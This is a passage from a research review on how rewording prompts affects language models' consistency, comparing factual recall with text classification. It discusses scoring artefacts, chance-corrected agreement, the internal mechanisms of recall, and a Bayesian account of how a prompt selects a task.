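These results suggest that examples are not a complete solution, but they may exaggerate the effect of the instruction. The permitted label words can differ from one instruction to another, and Webson and Pavlick found that label words can matter more than the instruction. The models are also from early 2023. The study did find an advantage in leaving the weights unchanged, since prompted models were much less affected by accidental patterns in their examples than fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which relied heavily on such patterns in their training data.

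Later models still differ widely in how much the prompt affects their labels on contested texts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hateful comments in Bangla, using four levels of prompt. Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o1 were relatively steady. Mixtral, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and GPT-3.5 Turbo were highly sensitive to the prompt, with mismatch rates above 26%. The levels follow a taxonomy that ranks prompts by how much detail they contain, so a model may change its label between levels because of new information as well as new wording.

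### Variation that comes from reading the answer

Hua and colleagues instead attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring software that fails to match the same answer when the model words it differently under different prompts. They base this on question answering and mathematics, where each question has a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a score based on matching words gives it only half credit. A second language model used as a judge can mark the two as equivalent.

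Multiple-choice scoring can fail in a similar way. One of their 12 templates includes the instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of an option letter as the first word may indicate little about its choice. Pecher and colleagues found the same weakness in minimal prompts, where the software compares label words that the model was very unlikely to write.

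The scoring method also affected which model looked best. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models on science questions once for each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average agreement was 0.30 when they scored the likelihood of the options and 0.92 when they used a judge. But a judge is not always necessary, since on mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent formulas produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

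Older models also show the improvement. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge scored the answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This supports the claim that the extreme sensitivity in some early reports came more from the scoring method than from the model.

Individual answers can still change with the template. Human annotators checked 300 questions from the six benchmarks, and for 27% of them at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues point to the chance-corrected agreement between templates, which they consider high because it was above 0.6 on every benchmark. Agreement was 0.81 for the whole sample, higher than for any single benchmark, probably because combining easy and hard benchmarks lowers the agreement expected by chance.

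A subjective task may have no reference answer for a judge to use. Identifying the label in a model's answer is also less of a problem when the prompt lists the labels. Pecher and colleagues checked their models' written answers by hand and concluded that simple text matching caused few errors, and nearly all the answers in Choi's free-generation test were valid labels. When a model writes "angry" under one wording of the prompt and "not angry" under another, better scoring software cannot remove the disagreement.

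## Studies that measure both uses in the same models

Most of the experiments so far test recall in some models and classification in others, so a difference between their results could come from the models. Fewer studies test both in the same models. None isolates all three differences between a typical knowledge probe and a typical fine-tuned classifier, but two come close to comparing facts with judgements using the same weights.

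### Recalled facts and fine-tuned classification

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, with ten instruction-tuned versions of it. They also tested two other pretrained models and their instruction-tuned counterparts. They measured consistency on facts with ParaRel, the set of reworded fact queries described earlier, and consistency on classification with four tasks from the benchmark introduced in *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022). All figures are percentages.

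| Model | Facts: right | Facts: same answer | Classification: right | Classification: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 71.8 | 81.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| Its ten tuned versions | 69.6 to 73.6 | 80.5 to 84.8 | 74.8 to 78.4 | 84.8 to 89.4 |
| T5-XL | 48.1 | 75.5 | 65.4 | 89.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL (tuned) | 55.0 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 63.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 84.0 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 55.0 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 85.8 |

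Classification looks steadier in all 15 models. Instruction tuning raised most of the scores, but its effect on factual answers varied. On facts, six of LLaMA's ten tuned versions gained more than 1.4 points, the smallest difference that Fierro and colleagues treat as meaningful, and none lost more than that. Falcon lost four points, possibly because the prompts did not suit it. In the BELIEF experiments, instruction tuning made Llama 2's recall less consistent. But *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, tuned models were less sensitive to the prompt than their base models.

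The two consistency columns measure different things. ParaRel rewords the query, for example from "X was born in" to "X is originally from". BECEL rewords the text to be classified and leaves any instruction unchanged. Jang and colleagues fine-tune a model on the task, then run one of the input sentences through a paraphrasing tool and check whether the label changes. The classification column therefore measures whether a fine-tuned model gives the same label to two texts with the same meaning. It doesn't measure the effect of rewording a prompt.

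Some of the label changes may also be correct. Jang and colleagues kept a paraphrase if three annotators gave it an average score of at least 4 out of 5 for similarity, which allows small changes of meaning. In MRPC, one of the four tasks, the model judges whether two sentences are equivalent, so a small change in the meaning of one sentence can change the right answer.

The weights also differ, because Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned every model, including the original LLaMA-7B, on each classification task but tested recall without training the models on it. The 2.8-point gap for LLaMA-7B is small given the amount of data. The benchmark has 4,406 reworded examples for SNLI, a set of inference problems, but only 248 for RTE, 202 for MRPC and 140 for WiC, and each task counts equally in the average. If the examples are independent, sampling error alone gives the 84.7% a 95% margin of about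 2.2 points either way.

### The same figures corrected for chance

Three of the four classification tasks have two labels, and SNLI has three. Chance agreement is lowest when a model spreads its answers evenly over the labels, so average chance agreement over the four tasks is at least (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/4, or about 0.46.

Chance agreement on facts is lower but harder to estimate. A program that always gives the most common answer for a ParaRel relation is right 23.1% of the time. If a model gives each answer about as often as that answer is correct, chance agreement is the sum of the squared answer shares, which is at least the square of the largest share (about 0.05) and at most the largest share itself (about 0.23). Fierro and colleagues do not report how often the models actually gave each answer, so these bounds rest on an assumption, and the following calculation for LLaMA-7B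 is only an illustration.

| | Observed agreement | Assumed chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, low estimate of chance | 0.819 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Facts, high estimate of chance | 0.819 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Classification | 0.847 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Recall now looks steadier than classification, which reverses the earlier order. The calculation also assumes balanced labels, the most favourable case for classification, because any imbalance would raise chance agreement and lower κ further. When the calculation is repeated for the ten tuned versions, recall comes out steadier in all ten with the low estimate and in nine with the high one.

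The reversal does not hold for T5-XL, where classification stays ahead under the same assumptions, at 0.80 against 0.74 or less. But this model seems to get much of its consistency from repeating one label. On RTE, it gave the same label to 94.0% of the reworded examples, although it was right on only 57.8% of the original ones. When a sentence was replaced by one with the opposite meaning, so that the label should have changed, the model changed it in only 19.0% of cases. Its true chance agreement must therefore be well above 0.46. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, by Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), reports the extreme case, in which a small fine-tuned model called Electra labelled every pair in MRPC "equivalent", which made it 100% consistent and 68.4% accurate.

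BERT-large is also more consistent at classification than at answering fact queries, both before and after correcting for chance. Elazar and colleagues found that its answers to fact queries were 61.1% consistent. After Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it, it kept the same label for an average of 89.2% of the reworded examples from the same four tasks. Correcting for chance agreement of 5% for facts and 46% for classification gives κ values of 0.59 and 0.80. The comparison is rough because different teams made the two measurements, but the gap is large.

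One likely reason for the difference between the models is that LLaMA-7B recalls facts more accurately. It got 71.8% of its facts right, while BERT-large got 48.1%. BERT's inconsistency may therefore be due more to weak recall in a small model than to fact queries in general.

### Factual questions and opinion questions

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (July 2026) avoid several of these problems by giving factual and opinion questions the same format. For questions with fixed answers, they used MMLU, the science questions of ARC, and CulturalBench, which covers knowledge of different cultures. The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of items from questionnaires about values. They tested instruction-tuned models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), without training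 them on any of the tasks and without random sampling. Every prompt told the model to pick exactly one labelled option.

They changed the prompts in seven ways. For each question and each kind of change, they calculated the majority share, which is the share of answers that match the most common one. The table gives the averages over all models and datasets.

| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Gap |
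|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options, such as 1 for A | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
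| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

The models answered factual questions more consistently than opinion questions, but option order and layout account for about two-thirds of the average gap. When only the wording changed, through paraphrases, logical equivalents or synonyms, consistency averaged 0.940 for factual questions and 0.916 for opinions, a gap of about two points. This smaller gap is more relevant to what happens when a colleague phrases the same instruction differently.

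The option-order row should be read with particular caution. The majority share for a question can't be lower than the share of versions answered correctly, since the correct answer is one of the answers being counted. An average of 0.485 therefore means that the models answered fewer than half of the reordered factual questions correctly. Instruction-tuned models usually do much better on MMLU and ARC. This may be because the software compared the letters the models chose without always matching them to the options they stood for. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options of factual questions, but they don't describe an equivalent step for opinions. Without one, a model that kept choosing "agree" as that option moved from A to D would count as inconsistent.

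Unlike most factual questions, opinion scales also have neighbouring answers. A model that moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" has changed its answer only slightly, but the majority share counts this the same as a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree".

The difference between the two groups of datasets is statistically significant (p is about 10⁻⁵⁷), and its size depends on the kind of prompt change. But each group has only three datasets, so this does not establish that opinion questions in general are less stable. In Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the test statistics for the effect of prompt changes were highest on the three opinion datasets, but in Qwen the highest was for ARC. The paper's separate summary for the six datasets repeats the figures for Gemma, so it adds nothing about the other models.

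Even with perfect measurements, the study would bear only indirectly on classification. Its opinion items ask for the model's own position, for example on whether a government should do more about inequality. A classification prompt supplies a text, which limits the reasonable answers, and can define the label. The opinion items do neither, and the model may have learned to avoid taking sides. The results are good evidence that changing the content of a question can affect the stability of the same model's answers, but they do not show that labelling a post as hateful is less stable than recalling a birthplace.

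### Facts and judgements about a supplied text

Two other studies from 2026 use judgements that are closer to classification. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of text, a role in which many developers now use them to evaluate other models' output. The models had four tasks: deciding whether a statement is factually correct, choosing the more relevant of two passages, choosing the better of two responses, and rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Only the instruction changed, so that one factuality prompt begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?"

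To allow for random variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of the two wordings twice. They calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

If a model gives the same answer 97% of the time when a prompt is repeated and 93% of the time when it is reworded, the result is −4 points. This difference can be misleading if the model's answers already vary a lot between repeats, because rewording can't lower agreement much further. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from results where agreement between repeats was below 90%.

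Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Coherence lost the most, about three times as much as the next task, and had the largest loss in 14 of the 16 models with usable results on every task. Factuality therefore lost at most about a third as much as coherence, but so did relevance and preference, which are also judgements. The clearest contrast in the study is between giving a rating and choosing between two answers.

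Coherence still came last when the researchers reduced the five ratings to two groups, so the number of possible ratings doesn't fully explain its position. But the models had been asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and a summary near the boundary could easily move from one group to the other. Coherence was also the task on which the fewest models were accurate, so it may simply have been the hardest.

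Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, concludes that knowledge makes labels more stable, the opposite of what Fierro and colleagues' raw scores suggest. (This Liu is not the lead author of the survey of prompting methods.) GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B labelled texts for two tasks, with 20 prompt wordings per task. In one task, TREC, the models sorted questions by the type of answer they need. In the other, they rated on a six-point scale the truth of statements checked by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Both tasks have six labels, and each model used the same weights for both, which removes two of the usual confounds.

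On TREC, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. On PolitiFact, neither model's average score varied by more than three points. But Liu scored the two tasks differently. TREC labels were right or wrong, while a PolitiFact rating received partial credit for being close:

score = 1 − (distance between the two ratings) / (largest possible distance)

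The scoring formula leaves little room for scores to differ. Liu's sample had equal numbers of statements with each of the six ratings, so a program that always chose one of the two middle ratings would score 0.70. Llama averaged 0.709 and GPT-4o mini 0.763. The formula also inflates agreement between wordings. Two sets of randomly chosen ratings would show 61% agreement, compared with 17% if only identical ratings counted.

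Liu repeated the PolitiFact analysis, counting only identical ratings as matches. Accuracy fell to about 30%, and pairs of wordings produced the same rating for between 46% and 71% of the statements. On TREC, GPT-4o mini's average agreement between pairs was about 71%, so its knowledge-based labels were no more consistent than its labels for question types, and probably less so. Liu still calls the PolitiFact labels stable because the level of agreement varied little from one pair of wordings to another, but this doesn't show that the labels themselves stayed the same. If every pair agreed on half of the statements, the level of agreement would not vary at all, but half the labels would still depend on which of the two wordings the researcher used.

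The study therefore shows how easily the ranking of two tasks can change with the scoring rule, even when the models and the number of labels stay the same. It does not show that knowledge stabilises labels.

### How much difficulty explains

Differences in difficulty could produce many of the results above. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. They ran 100 examples from each dataset under 24 set-ups, which combined two prompt wordings with different numbers of solved examples, amounts of meaningless text and degrees of random sampling. An answer counted as consistent only if it was the same under all 24.

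Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer under all 24 set-ups for 81% to 94% of the examples. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since answers that are nearly always right must nearly always match. But if a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would be right under all 24 set-ups for only about 48% of the examples (0.97²⁴). The models were more consistent than this because they made their mistakes on a few difficult examples.

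Sentiment classification may therefore seem more reliable than graduate science mainly because it is easier. The result also fits the contrast between BERT-large and LLaMA-7B. But the 24 set-ups mix several kinds of change, so the 92.4% does not measure the effect of wording alone.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within about a point of each other in accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. A model can also appear stable when its accuracy is very low. In a separate benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% on questions about financial tables but had the highest stability score of the 14 models, at 63%. That benchmark measures how much the score for each question varies, so a model that is always wrong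 appears perfectly stable.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could pay less attention to consistency because it will improve as models master each task. This is plausible for film reviews but much less so for a subjective task. When careful people disagree about the label, no accuracy score could approach 100% and show that the model's answers have become consistent.

Comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted classifiers have a similar problem with model size. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested small fine-tuned models such as BERT and large prompted models such as GPT-4o on the same four classification tasks. It altered the texts, for example by adding a negation or making the style more casual, and counted how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The prompted models were steadier overall, but they were also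 far larger, so the result does not show that leaving the weights unchanged made them steadier.

### An experiment that would separate the differences

Choi points out that low sensitivity in a fine-tuned model does not by itself show how fine-tuning changed it, because the model may have been just as insensitive before. The same applies to the other two differences, so a complete study needs matched conditions for all three.

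Suppose the texts are extracts from letters by well-known writers, each given with the writer's name but no clue to the writer's birthplace. The researcher can ask the model to recall a fact, such as the birthplace, or to judge the text of the same extract. Two kinds of question, two kinds of answer and two states of the weights make eight conditions.

| Question | Permitted answers | Trained on this task? | Example | Closest existing evidence |
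|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Open | No | "In which country was the writer born?" | BELIEF |
| Fact | Yes or no | No | "Was the writer born in France?" | Bellibatlu and colleagues, factuality |
| Fact | Open | Yes | As in the first row | Elazar and colleagues, with a consistency penalty |
| Fact | Yes or no | Yes | As in the second row | None of the studies above |
| Judgement | Open | No | "Which emotion does the letter express?" | None of the studies above |
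| Judgement | Yes or no | No | "Does the letter express anger?" | Pecher and colleagues, film reviews |
| Judgement | Open | Yes | As in the fifth row | None of the studies above |
| Judgement | Yes or no | Yes | As in the sixth row | Choi, search relevance |

The main measure would be chance-corrected agreement between wordings, κ. The effect of asking for a judgement is the κ for anger minus the κ for birthplaces, with yes-or-no answers and no training. Whether training steadies judgements more than facts is a difference between two changes:

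(κ for judgements after training − κ before) − (κ for facts after training − κ before)

If training raised κ from 0.70 to 0.90 for anger and from 0.75 to 0.80 for birthplaces, the gain would be 0.15 larger for anger (0.20 − 0.05). A researcher who compared only the trained anger classifier with the untrained birthplace query would also get 0.15 (0.90 − 0.75), but the match would be a coincidence. The second calculation subtracts anger's initial deficit of 0.05 from its 0.20 gain, instead of subtracting the birthplace gain, which also happens to be 0.05.

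The wordings should change by the same amount in every condition. The researcher could write ten sentence frames, such as "Answer yes or no:" and "Please state whether the following is true:", and use them for both kinds of yes-or-no question, with ten matching frames for the open questions. The researcher would train with one frame and test with the other nine, after checking that no frame reverses the meaning of the answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one factuality prompt had swapped those meanings, which made every model look less stable than it was. Running each prompt twice, as they did in the new version, would separate the effect of wording from random variation.

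Difficulty is harder to hold constant. One option is to choose birthplaces and letters on which the untrained model is equally accurate. Researchers should use a separate set of wordings to choose them, because a model that answers a question correctly by luck under one wording will often answer it incorrectly under another. For anger, this matching works only with letters on which nearly all annotators agree, so the contested letters need a separate analysis.

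Training also does somewhat different things for facts and judgements. Labelled examples of anger can teach the model what annotators count as anger, which it can then apply to new letters. Examples of birthplaces can teach it what kind of answer to give, but not where a writer missing from the examples was born. If training steadied judgements more than facts, this difference would be part of the explanation, and changing the prompts would not remove it.

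## What happens inside the model in each case

A model must retrieve the answer to a fact query from its weights, whereas a classification prompt supplies the text to be judged. Rewording the prompt could therefore interfere at different points in the two cases. Researchers have traced in some detail how a model recalls facts, but explanations of how a prompt sets up a classification task are more theoretical.

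### How a model recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden states using attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a component called the MLP, which transforms each hidden state separately. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token.

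Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a model completes queries such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), all of which the model had completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. When the researchers read this hidden state as if it were a prediction, the likeliest words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
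2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries information about the relation, here "is owned by", to the last token of the query.
3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick out one attribute of the subject, here "Apple".

The evidence comes from disabling parts of the model. Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers of GPT-2 removed about 88% of the related words from the subject's hidden state. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. This effect appeared in earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does.

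For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the final answer ranked first among all words in the attention update of at least one layer. It ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the third step involves selection. But for almost a third of the queries, the answer did not rank first in any layer's update, and reading hidden states as words is only an approximation.

The components also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same role for early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more.

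### Where a rewording can change the answer

In a left-to-right model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two queries begin with "Adriaan Pauw" and continue with "was born in" and "is native to", the hidden states for the name are identical, and so is the enrichment. Any difference in the answer must therefore arise when the model passes on the relation or extracts the attribute. A wording that starts with "The birthplace of" can also affect enrichment, because those words come before the name. This reasoning doesn't apply to BERT, where a token's hidden state also depends on the words after it.

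Two studies from 2026 suggest that right and wrong answers often diverge in a model's later layers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly as originally worded. With five such paraphrases per question, GPT-5 gave at least one wrong answer for 17.6% of the questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and Qwen2.5-3B did so for 82.2%. Ordinary rewording should cause fewer errors, since these paraphrases were designed to cause them. In the few cases the researchers traced layer by layer, the preference for the right or wrong answer diverged mostly in the later layers.

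*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact the model had memorised. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. The preference for either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt became readable mainly in late layers. It may begin earlier, though, because interpreting hidden states as words works worst in the early layers.

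### Recall after instruction tuning

Fierro and colleagues used the three steps to investigate why instruction tuning had made most of their LLaMA models more consistent on ParaRel. In all ten tuned versions, the subject's hidden state contained more words related to the subject than it did in LLaMA-7B, so tuning seems to have improved enrichment. They found no evidence that tuning improved the representation of the relation. In layers 3 to 8, where information about the relation was most prominent, the original model distinguished paraphrases from other queries about as well as the tuned versions did.

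Some tuned versions had more related words than LLaMA but were no more consistent, so better enrichment was not enough to make a model consistent. Among the ten models, the more consistent ones had a higher extraction rate, which is the share of queries where an attention update already points to the final answer. The correlation was significant in seven of the layers from 13 to 21, ranging from 0.65 in layer 21 to 0.93 in layer 19.

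The causal explanation for these correlations is a conjecture. The correlations come from only ten models, and the researchers tested many layers without reporting a correction for multiple comparisons. LLaMA itself had one of the highest extraction rates, although it was less consistent than most of the tuned versions. Fierro and colleagues attribute LLaMA's inconsistency to weak enrichment and that of some tuned models to weak extraction. Testing this explanation would require changing one step and checking whether consistency changes too.

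The benefit of instruction tuning also depends on the task. The instruction-tuned Dolly models were among the most sensitive to paraphrase on questions about cause and effect in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025). Fierro and colleagues' analysis cannot explain the consistency of the classifiers they fine-tuned, because it examined only factual recall.

### Facts that are stored but hard to use

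A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies of 100,000 people so that they controlled all the training data. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

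When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. More fine-tuning or a larger model did not make up for the lack of variety in pretraining.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person. When the model had been trained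 on varied biographies of each person, almost all the facts were predictable as soon as the person's name appeared.

Training on a single biography per person left the enrichment step incomplete. A question that contains only the name doesn't give the model the context it needs to retrieve the fact. This could explain some of the inconsistency in the ParaRel and BELIEF experiments, if real models had seen certain facts in only a few forms. But Allen-Zhu and Li measured whether a model could answer at all, not how often rewording changed its answer.

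Retrieving a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can classify it. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with models that could give almost everyone's birth date and fine-tuned them to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The table shows percentage accuracy on people whose questions were not in the training data. For the last column, training included examples with the fact written out before the answer, and the model also wrote out the fact first when tested.

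| Task | People in fine-tuning | Guessing | Answer only | Fact written out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Even or odd birth month | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Field of study, in five groups | 10,000 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 86.4 |
| Field of study, in five groups | 50,000 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |

Sorting 12 months into two groups should take far fewer than 10,000 examples. The hard part seems to be retrieving a fact and applying a rule to it without writing the fact down. The groups for fields of study were arbitrary, which made that task harder to learn than most real tasks.

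Limiting a factual question to yes or no can add a step. "Where was the writer born?" requires the model only to recall a birthplace, but "Was the writer born in France?" requires it to recall the birthplace and then compare it with France. A model could therefore be less reliable on the yes-or-no question, even though it has fewer possible answers. Models that reason before answering can reduce this difficulty by writing down the birthplace first.

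The same limitation may not apply when a model classifies a text in the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish facts stored in a model's weights from information in the prompt. They note that models can often reason about information in the prompt in several steps without writing them out. When someone asks whether a message is angry, the evidence is already in the prompt. This makes it plausible that classification is easier than applying a rule to recalled facts, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not compare the two under different wordings.

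### A prompt as a choice of task

For classification, one influential idea is that the prompt does not teach the model a task, but helps it identify one that it learned in pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea for prompts with solved examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can infer that the pattern is nationality and answer "Polish". They call the hidden pattern a concept. If there are finitely many concepts c, their formula for an answer y becomes

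p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt), with the sum over all concepts

The model's prediction is an average over possible tasks, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. More examples increase the weight of the right task. If each example is three times as probable under the right task as under its rival, four examples favour the right task by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. This calculation ignores the unnatural transitions between examples.

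Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions come to follow the right concept as the number of examples grows, but only in a simplified setting. They assume that every training document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces a word from each. They also assume that the language model has learned the resulting probabilities exactly. The right concept must differ enough from the others for the examples to outweigh the unnatural joins between them. Their experiments use small artificial datasets.

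The proof does not cover instructions or lists of labels, but the same reasoning can be extended to them. Suppose a prompt is "Third late train this week. Unbelievable." followed by "This message is". The model might treat this as a request for the writer's emotion or for the topic. Assume "angry" has a probability of 0.90 under the emotion reading and 0.02 under the topic reading, while "about" has probabilities of 0 and 0.70 respectively. Under one wording, the two readings have equal weight, while under another the emotion reading has a weight of only 0.20.

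The prompt could also list the permitted labels, "angry" and "not angry". If this list is 50 times as likely to appear in a prompt about emotion as in one about topic, the weight of the emotion reading for the second wording rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 50 / (0.20 × 50 + 0.80), or about 0.93. For simplicity, the word probabilities under each reading are left unchanged.

| Prompt | Weight of the emotion reading | Probability of "angry" | Probability of "about" |
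|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, no labels | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Wording 2, no labels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Wording 1, with labels | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Wording 2, with labels | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

"Angry" is the more probable of the two words under both wordings when the prompt includes the labels, but without them the more probable word depends on the wording. This matches what Pecher and colleagues found when they added instructions and labels to minimal prompts. Their probes suggest that on easy tasks, the hidden states already contained the information needed for the right label.

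Listing the labels doesn't resolve every ambiguity. In the earlier example of a quoted outburst, the list fits the writer's anger and the quoted person's equally well, so it doesn't change how much weight the model gives each reading, and rewording the prompt can still reverse the answer. To resolve this, the prompt has to define the label, as Errica and colleagues did when they specified that dates count as numbers.

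Researchers disagree about whether real models follow this calculation. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later versions of the theory, including one with less restrictive assumptions. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports an objection from other researchers, who found that language models violate the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average when it adds examples drawn from those predictions. The formula may still be a useful approximation, but the numbers above are only an illustration.

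### Tracing a task through the layers

We have less direct evidence about what rewording does inside a model that is working on a supplied text. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small example in which Llama 3.2 3B had to count repeated tokens. The correct count was 10, and the model answered 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10 under five wordings of the instruction.

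Just before layer 26, the hidden state pointed to the correct count, 10, under two of the wordings. The model answered 10 for one of them, but for the other, later processing changed the count to 14. Under another wording, the hidden state pointed to 8, but the model still answered 10. The instruction thus affected both the count the model had formed by that layer and what it did with that count afterwards. These results come from one task in one small model, so they don't show how often this happens.

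Multiple-choice questions may add a step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a two-stage process in which the model first chooses the content of an answer and then links it to a symbol such as B. If this is right, changing the order or labels of the options could cause an error in the second stage even when the model has chosen the correct content in the first. That may help explain why option order had such a large effect on both factual and opinion questions in the experiments of Kamal and colleagues.

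For opinions and other judgements, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) notes that earlier research on paraphrases mostly examined outputs. The study instead copies hidden states from the model's run on one wording into its run on another to see which states change the model's stance.

### How fine-tuning could reduce the role of the prompt

In the Bayesian picture, fine-tuning on a task gives that task a high weight before the model reads the instruction. Suppose an unfamiliar wording favours a rival task by a factor of ten. If the two tasks started with equal weight, the right task's weight would fall from 0.50 to about 0.09. If fine-tuning had raised its starting weight to 0.999, it would fall only to 0.99.

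This could explain why Choi's smaller models became less sensitive to the instruction, and why RoBERTa could often learn a task without one. But a model trained with a single instruction doesn't necessarily learn to ignore it. If every training example contains the same instruction, a model that always applies the learned rule has the same training loss as one that applies it only after that instruction. The two may still behave very differently when someone changes the prompt.

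The Llama model in Meng and colleagues' study that did badly on new templates may have learned a rule of the second kind. Training with several wordings penalises some of these rules, although Sadrieh found that different wordings can pull individual weights in opposite directions. Both explanations are conjectures, because these studies did not locate the learned rule in the weights or show how a new instruction prevents the model from using it.

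### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, take a more general approach that applies to both facts and classification. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a mathematical function, with a hidden state h as its input and the log probability of the next token y as its output. If two prompts produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

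log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the limit is 2, which allows the probability of the token to change by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. The actual change may be much smaller, and in this approximation it is zero if the hidden state moves at right angles to the gradient. So a high limit doesn't show that the outputs differ, though a low one would guarantee that they are similar.

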